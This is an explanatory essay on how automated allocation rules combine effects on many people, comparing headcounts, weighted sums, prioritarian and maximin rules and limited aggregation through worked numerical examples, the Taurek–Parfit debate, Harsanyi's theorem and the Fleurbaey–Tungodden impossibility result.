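# Counting versus weighing in AI decision rules that affect many people

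## Headcounts, weighted sums and priority to the worst off

A decision rule for many people chooses one option based on what each option would do to each person. Hospitals, aid agencies and software companies now build such rules into programs that match kidney donors with patients, rank people for scarce livers, select households for cash grants and train chatbots. One option is rarely best for everybody, so the rule has to combine different people's gains and losses. Philosophers call this aggregation. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how to do it, and moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether to do it at all.

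A program can count the people an option helps, or it can weigh how much the option does for each of them. The two methods agree when everyone gains or loses the same amount. If every transplant added ten years of life, the plan with the most transplants would also add the most years. When the effects differ in size, counting people and adding up effects can lead to different plans, and it also starts to matter whether the people who gain were badly off to begin with.

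### Four options for sixteen people

Suppose sixteen people have well-being scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten score 80, three score 50, two score 10 and one scores 1. An agency can choose only one of four options, each of which helps one group and leaves everyone else's score unchanged.

| Option | Who gains | People helped | Total gain in points | Total gain in square roots | Lowest score afterwards |
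|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten people, from 80 to 82 | 10 | 20 | 1.11 | 1 |
| B | three people, from 50 to 70 | 3 | 60 | 3.89 | 1 |
| C | two people, from 10 to 30 | 2 | 40 | 4.63 | 1 |
| D | one person, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 2 |

A headcount rule picks the option that helps the most people or harms the fewest, whatever the size of the effect on each. It needs a cut-off, which is the level of benefit or harm at which a person starts to count. Write $w_i$ for person $i$'s present score, $w_i(X)$ for the same person's score under option $X$, and $c$ for the cut-off. The rule then picks the option with the largest

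$$N(X) = \text{number of people } i \text{ with } w_i(X) - w_i \ge c.$$

With a cut-off of one or two points, A wins with ten people. With a cut-off of three points, nobody in A counts, so B wins with three people. C does not win at any cut-off, because the people in B and C gain the same 20 points and B has one more person. In this example, the choice of cut-off determines whether comfortable people get a small benefit or people in the middle get a large one.

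A weighted sum adds up the size of the effect on each person, sometimes multiplied by a weight $a_i$ for that person:

$$S(X) = \sum_i a_i\,[\,w_i(X) - w_i\,].$$

With every weight equal to 1, the sum picks B, by 60 points to C's 40.

A prioritarian rule puts each score through a function $g$ before adding:

$$P(X) = \sum_i g(w_i(X)), \quad g \text{ increasing and concave.}$$

"Increasing" means a higher score always has a higher value. "Concave" means each point adds less value than the one before it. If $g$ is the square root, a 20-point rise from 10 to 30 adds 2.31, while a 20-point rise from 50 to 70 adds 1.30. The rule picks C.

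Maximin picks the option under which the worst-off person does best, which is the one with the largest $\min_i w_i(X)$. A, B and C all leave somebody at 1. D raises the lowest score to 2, so maximin picks D, and would do so however much the other options gave everyone else.

Everyone here agrees on the facts about the sixteen people. The choice of rule alone determines who gets help, so the reasons for each rule matter a lot.

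### Whether the numbers should count at all

The best-known attack on counting is *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), by the philosopher John Taurek. He discussed a case in which six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the entire supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people think the drug's owner ought to save the five. Taurek denied that the owner has any such duty.

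Taurek's first argument starts from friendship. If David were the owner's friend and the five were strangers, many people would find it permissible to save David. But if the five had signed a contract for the drug, the owner would have to hand it over despite liking David. Taurek reasoned that if five deaths were so much worse than one that they created a duty to save the five, liking David would not release the owner from that duty either. So either it is wrong to save David, or the owner has no such duty.

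Taurek's deeper argument concerns what makes a loss bad. He imagines that David now owns the drug himself and is told that five deaths are worse than his own. David replies, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six people, their own death is worse, and no one loses five lives. Taurek contrasted people with objects in a fire. Someone who values six objects equally will rescue five rather than one, because the five together are worth five times as much to their owner. A person's loss matters because of what it means to that person, so on this view the losses of different people can't be added together, just as many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

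If Taurek had no ties to any of the six, he would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek was only reporting what he would do, and that readers often mistake this for a claim that others must do the same. His position permits saving either group, so a programmer could not turn it into a ranking of options A to D.

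Derek Parfit replied to Taurek within a year, in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Taurek had accepted that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the owner of the arm may do so. Parfit set this out as an argument with premises and asked whether some difference between the owner and the bystander could defeat it. One obvious difference is that the owner would lose his own arm by saving the other person's life, whereas the bystander would lose nothing. A permission to protect oneself need not extend to people with nothing at stake. Parfit also argued that numbers count, by appealing to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

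Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed the appeal to equality into a fuller argument. Suppose one person is stranded on each of two rocks, and a boat can reach only one rock in time. Each person has a moral claim to help, which is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose. Here the two claims balance. If a second person is then added to the north rock and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer makes no difference to how the rescuer decides. He can fairly object that the rescuer gives weight to everyone's life but his. To meet the objection, the rescuer has to let the extra person break the tie and steer north.

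Muñoz thinks that this argument relies on more than equality. In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if swapping two voters' preferences never changes the result, and responsive if one extra vote always breaks a tie. Counting lives resembles majority rule, which has both properties. Taurek's view resembles a unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto. A unanimity rule is anonymous, so it favours nobody, but it is not responsive. The same is true of a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. So a person can treat everyone as equals and still decline to count. Muñoz conjectures that no argument neutral between the two camps will settle the dispute.

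Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, raises different doubts. A lottery that gave the north rock a two-in-three chance would also let the newcomer make a difference, without guaranteeing rescue to the larger group. The tie-break also gives each person in the larger group the same complaint whether that group has two members or a billion, though most people feel the case for the billion is far stronger. And once harms differ in size, something has to prevent a large group of people with headaches from tying with a dying person, because one more headache would then break the tie. Scanlon later called his treatment of aggregation the least satisfactory part of his book.

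Taurek's opponents have the stronger argument in the simple case, if only because almost nobody can accept a coin toss between saving one life and saving fifty. But everyone in Taurek's drug case faces the same loss. The replies to him defend saving more people when each would lose the same amount, and adding up the losses gives that answer too. They don't support choosing A over B, where each person in the larger group gains two points and each person in the smaller group gains twenty.

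### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Utilitarians have long judged an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he derived the sum from assumptions about risk.

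The setting is a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lays out what the theorem assumes:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries from worse to better for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. There are then numbers $u_i(x)$, one for each outcome $x$, such that a lottery is better for person $i$ exactly when the probability-weighted average of those numbers is higher.
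- The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. Economists call this the strong ex ante Pareto condition; "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

From these it follows that, with suitably chosen units for each person's utility, the overall value of a lottery $p$ is

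$$V(p) = \sum_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x).$$

Here is a sketch of the proof. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what they would expect from each lottery. The overall ranking also follows expected utility, so the overall value of the coin toss must be the average of the two lotteries' overall values. A function that always turns averages into averages is linear, so overall value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. The Pareto condition makes every weight positive. Changing the units of each $u_i$ can absorb its weight, so equal weights need a further argument about how one person's units compare with another's.

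In Harsanyi's other argument, an impartial observer has to choose an option without knowing which of the sixteen people he will be. He has an equal chance of being each of them, so his expected gain is 1.25 points under A, 3.75 under B, 2.5 under C and about 0.06 under D. He chooses B, the option with the largest sum.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the most serious objection, that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose that for each of the sixteen people a certain score of 25 is exactly as good as a coin toss between 0 and 100. Then the utility that fits their rankings is the square root of the score, since the square root of 25 is 5, halfway between 0 and 10, the square roots of 0 and 100. Harsanyi's formula would add up these square roots and pick C. Greaves answers that the word "well-being" had no exact quantity attached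 to it before decision theory, so Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning and confused nothing. That is a fair defence of Harsanyi, but it is less help to an agency whose scores come from a questionnaire, because the theorem justifies adding those scores only if they match how people rank gambles.

The Pareto condition also has critics. One objection compares two lotteries, each involving the same two people. In the first, a coin toss puts both of them at 100 or both at 0. In the second, it puts one at 100 and the other at 0. Each person has the same prospects in both lotteries, so the condition implies that the lotteries are equally good. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first, because the two people always end up equal, and so will reject the condition on which the theorem depends.

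### Priority, and the worst-off person

Derek Parfit gave the standard statement of the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Utilitarians often favour the poor too, but only because a given sum of money usually does a poor person more good. Parfit's claim applies even when the benefits are the same size. In the example, B and C both offer gains of 20 points, but a prioritarian gives more weight to each gain in C because it goes to someone at 10.

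Giving priority to the worst off differs from valuing equality. Parfit compared badly off people to climbers at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is standing lower down. Likewise, on the priority view, how much priority a person gets depends only on their own level. The two views lead to different choices when nobody gains from more equality. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, give an example in which two people could have 1 and 10 units of a resource, or 1 and 1. A strict egalitarian prefers 1 and 1, although it makes no one better off, while a prioritarian prefers 1 and 10 because $g$ always rises with the score.

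Parfit left it to judgement how much priority the badly off should get, but for a program somebody has to write down $g$, and its shape can decide the case. If $g(w) = w^{0.9}$, which is almost a straight line, the rule picks B, as the plain sum does. If $g$ is the square root, it picks C. If $g(w) = -1/w$, which is also increasing and concave for positive scores, the move from 1 to 2 outweighs everything else and the rule picks D. Two agencies could therefore both claim to give priority to the worse off and help entirely different people.

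The dispute over Harsanyi also raises a conceptual worry. Calling $g$ concave requires a scale of well-being that exists independently of $g$. If Greaves is right that the word "well-being" fixes no such scale, it is unclear how a prioritarian who adds the square roots of well-being differs from a utilitarian who measures well-being in those units to begin with. McCarthy defends the principle at the heart of the priority view but argues that the view itself fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds. The worry is milder for someone building an allocation system, since the system has to adopt some scale anyway and can define $g$ on that. But anyone who reuses a form of $g$ on a different scale has to check what it implies there.

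Maximin gives absolute priority to the worst off. Its philosophical source is John Rawls, who objected that weighing some people's losses against larger total gains to others ignores the separateness of persons. His difference principle allows the more productive to have more only insofar as this does the most for the least advantaged. Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which place in society they would occupy. Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected value, whereas Rawls's considers only the worst place, which Greaves calls a highly non-standard way to choose under risk.

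Rawls defended this rule for choosers who have no probabilities to work with, care little for gains above a decent minimum, and could hardly bear to fall below it. Those reasons suit his subject, the founding of a society's institutions, but not the case of the sixteen people, where the agency knows every score and a floor of 2 is scarcely more bearable than a floor of 1. Picking D means giving up 40 points for two people who are almost as badly off, and it is hard to find support for that in Rawls's reasoning.

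### Limited aggregation

The remaining rule starts from two judgements. Many people think that sparing enough people from paralysis can take priority over saving one life, but that curing mild headaches cannot, however many there are. A sum and a standard prioritarian rule both violate the second judgement, because they favour curing the headaches if there are enough of them. Maximin violates the first, because it always favours saving the life, even against a million cases of paralysis. A headcount rule can fit both judgements if its cut-off lies between a headache and paralysis, but it would then let one person die to spare just two from paralysis, and it would ignore headaches even when nothing worse was at stake.

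Limited aggregation is the view that claims may add up only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Its most developed form is by Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, called it Aggregate Relevant Claims. As Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out, the procedure runs like this:

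1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the lower the level from which the gain starts.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

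To apply this to the sixteen people, suppose for illustration that the strength of a claim is the gain in the square root of the person's score, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least half as strong as its strongest competitor. Each person in C then has a claim of 2.31, the strongest of all. Each claim in B is relevant because its strength, 1.30, is more than half of that. The claims in A, at 0.11 each, are not relevant. Neither is the claim in D, at 0.41, because the person there, though the worst off, would gain only a single point. The relevant claims add up to 4.63 for C and 3.89 for B, so C wins.

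That matches the prioritarian answer, but the two rules can disagree when the groups are larger. If B gains a fourth person, both rules switch to B, with a total of 5.18. If A grows instead, the plain sum switches to A at 31 people and the prioritarian rule at 42. Limited aggregation still chooses C even if A helps a billion people, because it never adds their claims to the total.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposed that a weaker claim is relevant if the person who holds it, with as much concern for himself as morality permits, could rightly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. He may use his own resources to save himself from paraplegia rather than save a dying stranger, but he may not do so to avoid a headache. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, connects this test to duties of rescue, arguing that a person cannot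 demand help at a stranger's expense if, given the choice, that person would have had a duty to give way. Lazar also sees a practical reason to state such principles formally: advances in artificial intelligence have created a demand for ethical theories precise enough to guide decisions under risk.

The philosopher John Halstead objected that one can keep adjusting a theory until it fits the verdicts one wanted. Voorhoeve replied that moral theory always works by fitting principles to both confident judgements and deeper ideals, and that his test rests on an ideal, sympathy with each person taken separately. This reply is reasonable, but a designer still has to turn "strong enough" into a number, and the test gives clear guidance only at the extremes. The view also has difficulty with cases where a single option helps people whose claims differ greatly in strength.

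### What each rule has to measure

The rules differ in how much a program must know about each person to apply them. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) separates comparisons of differences, such as whether a concert ticket would add more to one friend's enjoyment than to another's, from comparisons of levels, such as which friend is worse off. A sum requires comparable differences, but people's scores can start from different zero points. Maximin requires comparable levels, and the sizes of the gains do not matter. A prioritarian rule requires both kinds of comparison, and limited aggregation requires both plus a threshold for relevance. A headcount requires only knowing whether the effect on each person reaches the cut-off.

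Measurement errors therefore affect the three rules differently. Suppose the agency has misjudged the two people in C, who are at 30 and would rise to 50. Their gain is still 20 points each, so the sum still picks B. But C is now worth only 3.19 in square roots, so the prioritarian rule switches from C to B. Suppose instead that the levels were right but the three people in B would gain 13 points each, not 20. B's total then falls to 39, one point below C's, and the sum switches to C. With a cut-off of two points, the headcount picks A in both cases. It would also pick A if the two people in C stood to gain 80 points each. It is this stable because it ignores people's starting levels and how far their gains exceed the cut-off, which is information the agency may badly want.

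Counting appeals to the people who build automated systems largely because it needs little data. Kuppler and colleagues divide such systems into a decision task and a prediction task. The decision task is to set a rule, for example that a jobseeker gets a place on a support programme if and only if he or she has a certain attribute. If nobody can observe the attribute in time, a model has to predict it. Predicting a yes-or-no attribute is a classification problem, one of the most familiar kinds in machine learning. In their example the attribute is whether a jobseeker is still unemployed six months after registering, which an employment agency's old files record for every past client.

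Predicting how much a person would gain is harder. The designer needs to know how the same jobseeker would fare with the programme and without it, and the files show only one outcome. Giving priority to the worst off also requires a scale for comparing one person's hardship with another's. Harsanyi thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, and he was probably right. Even so, a team with a deadline can count cases long before it can agree on a scale, and outsiders can check a count more easily than a total of estimated well-being.

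Designers who use a count still have to make a value judgement. They must decide whether two points of well-being are enough for a person to count or three are needed, and that choice moved the headcount rule from A to B. Counting is a sound shortcut where the benefits are nearly equal in size. Kuppler and colleagues assume this for simplicity, taking a given amount of a resource to be equally valuable to everyone. In a working system, that assumption is an empirical claim about the people the system serves, and their files may well show it to be false.

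## Small harms spread over many people

A headcount rule with a cut-off ignores every effect smaller than the cut-off, so it can miss a large total harm made up of small losses to many people. Suppose an agency wants to create as few victims as possible, and counts someone as a victim if they lose at least 5 units of well-being. One plan takes 1,000 units from one person, which creates one victim. Another plan takes 4 units from each of 250 people, which also totals 1,000 units but creates no victims, so the agency picks it.

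For a single decision, that may be the better plan, since a loss of 4 units could be trivial. But suppose the agency makes fifty decisions of this kind and the same 250 people bear the loss each time. Each of them loses 200 units, forty times the cut-off, and the agency still records no victims. In general, a loss of size $L$ goes uncounted whenever more than $L/c$ people share it equally, where $c$ is the cut-off. In this example, 201 people would be enough.

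An obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to each person's running total of losses, but this gives an agency that wants a low count a reason to keep taking from people it has already harmed. After two decisions, each person has lost 8 units and the agency records 250 victims. The other forty-eight decisions take another 192 units from each person without adding to the count.

Dropping the cut-off causes a different problem. Every loss then counts as one victim, however small, so the agency, which minimizes the number of victims, will ruin one person rather than slightly harm two. A cut-off of 5 units removes this problem only for losses below 5. The agency will still take 1,000 units from one person to avoid taking 5 from each of two.

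In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described the moral puzzle behind the fifty decisions. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain imperceptibly, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

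Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He argued that a pain can get worse by an amount its victim cannot detect, so each press may do a little harm to a thousand people. He also argued that even if a single press harms nobody, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great suffering. An agency that judges each decision separately and discards anything below a cut-off will overlook both kinds of wrong.

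### Large totals made of small gains

A plain sum avoids this problem. It counts a loss of 1,000 units whether one person bears it or 250 people share it, and 50,000 units after fifty such decisions. Its fault is that many small effects can outweigh large ones. In the example of the sixteen people, the sum switched to option A once A helped 31 comfortable people, and the square-root prioritarian rule switched at 42.

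If each gain is smaller, more people must gain before either rule chooses A. If each comfortable person gained only a tenth of a point instead of 2 points, the plain sum would switch to A at 601 people and the square-root rule at 829. A more steeply curved function would delay the switch but not prevent it, because each small gain still adds a fixed positive amount, and enough of these exceed any finite total.

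T. M. Scanlon's transmitter room example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the usual way to show why this looks like a fault. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that will last another hour. Scanlon concludes that "we should not wait, no matter how many viewers there are".

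Suppose an hour of shocks harms Jones by 1,000 units and the interruption harms each viewer by a hundredth of a unit. Adding up the harms then favors leaving Jones under the equipment once there are more than 100,000 viewers. The philosopher James Hart notes that unrestricted adding has such consequences even if each of the many would suffer only a fleeting itch. A headcount with no cut-off is worse, since it favors leaving Jones there to spare just two viewers. A headcount with a cut-off of 5 units favors rescuing him, because each viewer's harm is too small to count. So the cut-off has a purpose, but by excluding small harms it also excludes the losses of the 250 people.

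### The Fleurbaey–Tungodden theorem

It would be good to have a rule that rescues Jones and also lets one person bear a tiny loss when everyone else gains a great deal. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved in 2010 that no transitive ranking of outcomes can do both if it also meets three conditions that most economists take for granted. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, sets out the five axioms:

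- **Minimal aggregation.** For at least one size of population, a tiny loss to one person does not block large gains to everyone else.
- **Minimal non-aggregation.** A large gain to a worst-off person below a poverty line takes precedence over tiny losses to any number of the best-off people, if they stay above a higher line.
- **Replication invariance.** If one outcome is at least as good as another, this remains true when both populations contain $k$ copies of each person.
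- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone is better off in one outcome, that outcome is better.
- **Pigou–Dalton transfer.** Moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total or reversing their order, does not make things worse.

A numerical version of Sakamoto's proof shows how minimal aggregation and minimal non-aggregation conflict. It starts with one poor person at 20 points and nine rich people at 80. Suppose minimal aggregation allows the poor person to lose 1 point so that the nine can gain 5 each, and minimal non-aggregation puts a 10-point gain for a worst-off person ahead of preventing a 1-point loss for every rich person. The next step is to make a hundred copies of everyone.

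| Step | Each of 100 poor people | Each of 900 rich people | Axioms that approve the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | |
| The poor lose 1 each and the rich gain 5 each | 19 | 85 | Minimal aggregation, replication invariance |
| One poor person gains 10, the rich lose 1 each, and the poor then share the 10 | 19.1 | 84 | Minimal non-aggregation, Pigou–Dalton transfer |
| Five more rounds like the last | 19.6 | 79 | The same |

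The axioms imply that each outcome is at least as good as the one before, so the last must be at least as good as the first. But all thousand people are worse off than at the start, so by weak Pareto the last outcome is worse. Each round of help to the poor resembles the rescue of Jones. A hundred poor people have to share each 10-point gain, while every rich person loses a full point every time.

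Fleurbaey and Tungodden called the dilemma a choice between two tyrannies. Someone who gives up minimal non-aggregation can add up everyone's gains and losses, but must then let Jones suffer for the sake of the viewers. Someone who gives up minimal aggregation and keeps the other four axioms ends up with a refinement of maximin, under which the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everyone else.

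Replication invariance is the most tempting axiom to drop. Fleurbaey and Tungodden themselves offered a rule without it, which ranks people from worst off to best off and divides the weight by a constant factor at each step up the ranking. Sakamoto finds that in large populations the weights shrink almost to nothing. If the factor is 1.01 and the weights apply to the square roots of people's levels, the rule ranks a million people at 100 above one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 people at 300. Following the rule would spare one person a 10-point loss but deny 200 points to each of 999,000 people.

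Sakamoto's own proposal, in a version revised in 2025, starts by asking how many people have to gain before one person's small loss gives way. If some fixed number is enough however large the population, the contradiction returns with only weak Pareto and minimal non-aggregation. If the gainers must instead be a fixed proportion of the population, a consistent ranking exists, provided it need not satisfy replication invariance. An example is

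$$V_n(u) = \lambda_n \sum_{i:\,u_i<\theta} (u_i - \theta) \;+\; (1-\lambda_n)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s well-being, $\theta$ is a poverty line, $n$ is the number of people and $\lambda_n$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can change with $n$. The left-hand term adds up how far people fall below the line. The right-hand term is average well-being. If every viewer loses a hundredth of a unit, the average falls by about a hundredth of a unit whether there are a million viewers or a billion, so their losses can't pile up against Jones.

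This works for Jones, but Sakamoto points out that with $\lambda_n = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0$, the formula also counts it as an improvement if one person in a huge nation falls from 0 to −100 while everyone else rises from 100 to 200. With the same settings, the formula would justify taking 100 points from everyone else in a nation of 100 million to give one point each to 1,000 people below the line, because the gains add 200 to the total and the losses subtract only 80. The formula meets the requirement that one person's small loss must not block everyone else's large gains, but a thousand people's small losses can still block them.

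### Objections to limited aggregation

Limited aggregation avoids the theorem by giving up transitivity. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death and a hundred mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, but no number of mild impairments outweighs a death. Then each option loses to one of the others. Tomlin is convinced by the defenders' reply that what shows disrespect to one person may depend on who else needs help. He thinks the view faces a much more damaging problem when a single group contains people with claims of different strengths.

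Voorhoeve's procedure counts a claim only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Tomlin considers a version that compares each claim with the strongest claim anywhere in the case. He imagines a lifeboat crew heading for a hundred people who face mild impairment, instead of ten who face severe impairment. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. Mild impairment is not relevant to death, so the hundred claims no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, and the ten win. Under this version, the crew should turn around because the group they were about to save now includes a dying person.

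A claim could instead be measured against the strongest claim on the opposite side. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person. Now one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing the same mild impairment join the ten. The single mild impairment counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion do not because they are compared with a death. That one extra claim can therefore tip the decision towards saving the dying person's group. Tomlin tries two more standards of comparison and finds that each still allows an extra claim to make a group less worth saving. These cases led him to give up limited aggregation, which he had previously accepted.

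Hospital budgets also make it hard to decide which claims to compare. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 operation to survive, and a billion people who each need a headache pill that costs a tenth of a cent. The hospital could help any two of these patients, so strictly speaking none of their claims compete. It could instead compare every claim with the strongest one, which is roughly how a proposed Dutch scheme works. But suppose one dying patient is cheap to save, some severe impairments are very expensive to treat, and a great many mild ones are cheap. The hospital saves the dying patient and then spends the rest on a few severe impairments. It ignores the mild ones because they are trivial compared with the patient's death, even though it has already prevented that death.

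Joe Horton published a related dilemma in 2018, which Hart retells with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. This version assumes that four lost limbs balance one death, four lost fingers balance one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers are not relevant to death.

- Ward A has one dying man and Ward B has five people about to lose a limb. Ward B wins.
- Ward C has a hundred people facing paraplegia and Ward D has a thousand about to lose a finger. Ward D wins.

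If administrators merge the losing wards, A and C, and the winning wards, B and D, the winners ought to win again. But then the hospital would let a man die and a hundred people become paraplegic to save five limbs and a thousand fingers, and Hart thinks no acceptable view can allow that. So A and C have to win once they are merged, although each lost separately. Hart adds that if the wards are paired differently, A and C win even before the merger. A beats D, because fingers are not relevant to death, and C beats B.

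Hart accepts all this but denies that it refutes the view. A football team with better individual players can lose to a team that plays well together. Claims interact too, since the presence of a dying man changes whether lost fingers should count. This answer is reasonable if the hospital can see all four wards at once. But a program that handles requests two at a time as they arrive would send help to different patients depending on which requests arrived together.

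Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, extended the attack to choices made one after another. It seems right to cure a stranger's headache even if doing so creates a minuscule risk that somebody else will die, since people drive to the pharmacy for each other all the time. But if someone makes that choice often enough, each time for a different stranger, the whole series amounts to curing a vast number of headaches at the cost of a life. Limited aggregation permits each choice and forbids the result. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the conflict does not depend on risk. Let twenty arms outweigh a life and twenty fingers outweigh an arm, while no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer faces three choices on three days, each between different islands:

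| Day | Options | What limited aggregation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | Save the arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | Save the fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | Save the life |

By Wednesday night the rescuer has saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each (2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers).

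Wu replies that the argument mixes two ways of judging a series of choices. A rescuer can decide each day by the reasons that the people affected by that day's choice give him, or he can pick the best plan for all three days. Either approach is coherent, and trouble arises only for someone who insists on both. Horton objects that if the rescuer plans ahead, what he should do on Monday depends on whether he will live until Wednesday. Wu answers that this objection assumes that on Monday only the people affected that day matter, which a planner has already rejected. Wu's answer works as a defence of consistency, but anyone who writes a rule in advance still has the practical burden of forecasting which choices will come up.

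### Small risks of grave harm

A certain death can also be split into a million one-in-a-million risks, each of which looks negligible alone. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) asks how limited aggregation should apply to such risks. In his main example, there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, and a hundred Texans will certainly die without help. Saving the New Yorkers would prevent 800 deaths on average, compared with 100 for saving the Texans.

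On the *ex ante* approach, the strength of each person's claim is the harm multiplied by its probability. Each New Yorker's claim is then about as strong as a claim against a harm one ten-thousandth as bad as death. That is too weak to count against a certain death, so the approach favors the Texans. Francis then changes the risk into a lottery that will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random. If we can either stop the lottery or save one named Californian, the *ex ante* approach implies that we should save the Californian and let the 800 die.

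The *ex post* approach treats a victim nobody can yet identify like one who is already known. This protects the 800, but it would also seem to forbid vaccinating a hundred million children against a serious disease if the vaccine carried a one-in-a-million risk of death, even though it would improve every child's prospects. Francis raises another objection. Suppose Bill alone faces a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of death, and removing it would leave 99 million other people with broken fingers. Surely preventing the broken fingers should come first. The *ex post* approach reverses this verdict if 99 million people, including Bill, each face the same risk, because somebody will then probably die. Whether the fingers count therefore depends on how many people share Bill's risk, although limited aggregation is meant to compare people one at a time.

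He separates two roles that "strength" had covered. The worst harm a person might suffer determines whether their claim is serious enough to count, and their expected loss determines how far it can exclude other people's claims. The New Yorkers' claims then count against the Texans', and the larger expected number of lives decides the case. Bill's claim also counts, but it is too weak to exclude the claim of someone facing a broken finger.

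Horton finds one consequence of this repair unacceptable. If one randomly chosen Californian will die and every Texan will get a migraine, it requires a rescuer to prevent the migraines rather than the death, provided the migraines are together worse than one death. Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Making them accounts for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, and air pollution kills about 3.3 million people a year. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines must therefore remove the screens, but many more would object if making them poisoned several known people with a rare allergy.

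The reply makes the distinction between known and unknown victims plausible, but it also removes much of limited aggregation's appeal to public agencies. An agency that sets a policy for millions of people usually imposes a small risk on each of them. If none of those risks is large enough to exclude a minor harm, the rule counts every claim and adds up expected losses, as a plain sum does.

### Harm as a number for machines

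Computer scientists have run into the same difficulties. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, wanted a definition of harm that an AI system could use to choose the least harmful action. In their definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of utility and worse than what some alternative would have brought about. The amount of harm is

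$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u') - u\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the person's actual utility, $d$ is the default and $u'$ is the utility that the alternative would have produced. If several alternatives qualify, the largest figure counts.

The default against which harm is measured matters even when a system adds up harms. Suppose a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Maximising total utility favours killing him. If the default is everyone's current state of health, killing him causes a large harm and leaving him alone harms nobody, so a system that minimises total harm lets him go. But such a system still allows enough headaches to outweigh a death.

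The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks people should accept that conclusion. As Beckers and colleagues present his argument, he compares one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people. Most people think the death is worse than the headaches. The headaches seem worse than the risk, because people with headaches will drive to a shop for pills, and Norcross assumes the drive carries about that risk. Yet if poisonous gas exposed a city of five million to the same risk, most people would think it worse than a single death, which makes the three judgements circular.

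Beckers and colleagues avoid the circular reasoning by using probability weighting, which replaces each probability $p$ with a weight $w(p)$ that reflects how people react to it. Drivers have long experience of arriving safely and treat their risk as zero, whereas people who read about an unfamiliar gas exaggerate its risk. The two risks therefore get different weights even though their probabilities are similar. This is a good explanation of why people judge as they do, but it would be dangerous for an AI to weight risks this way, because about five people die in both cases.

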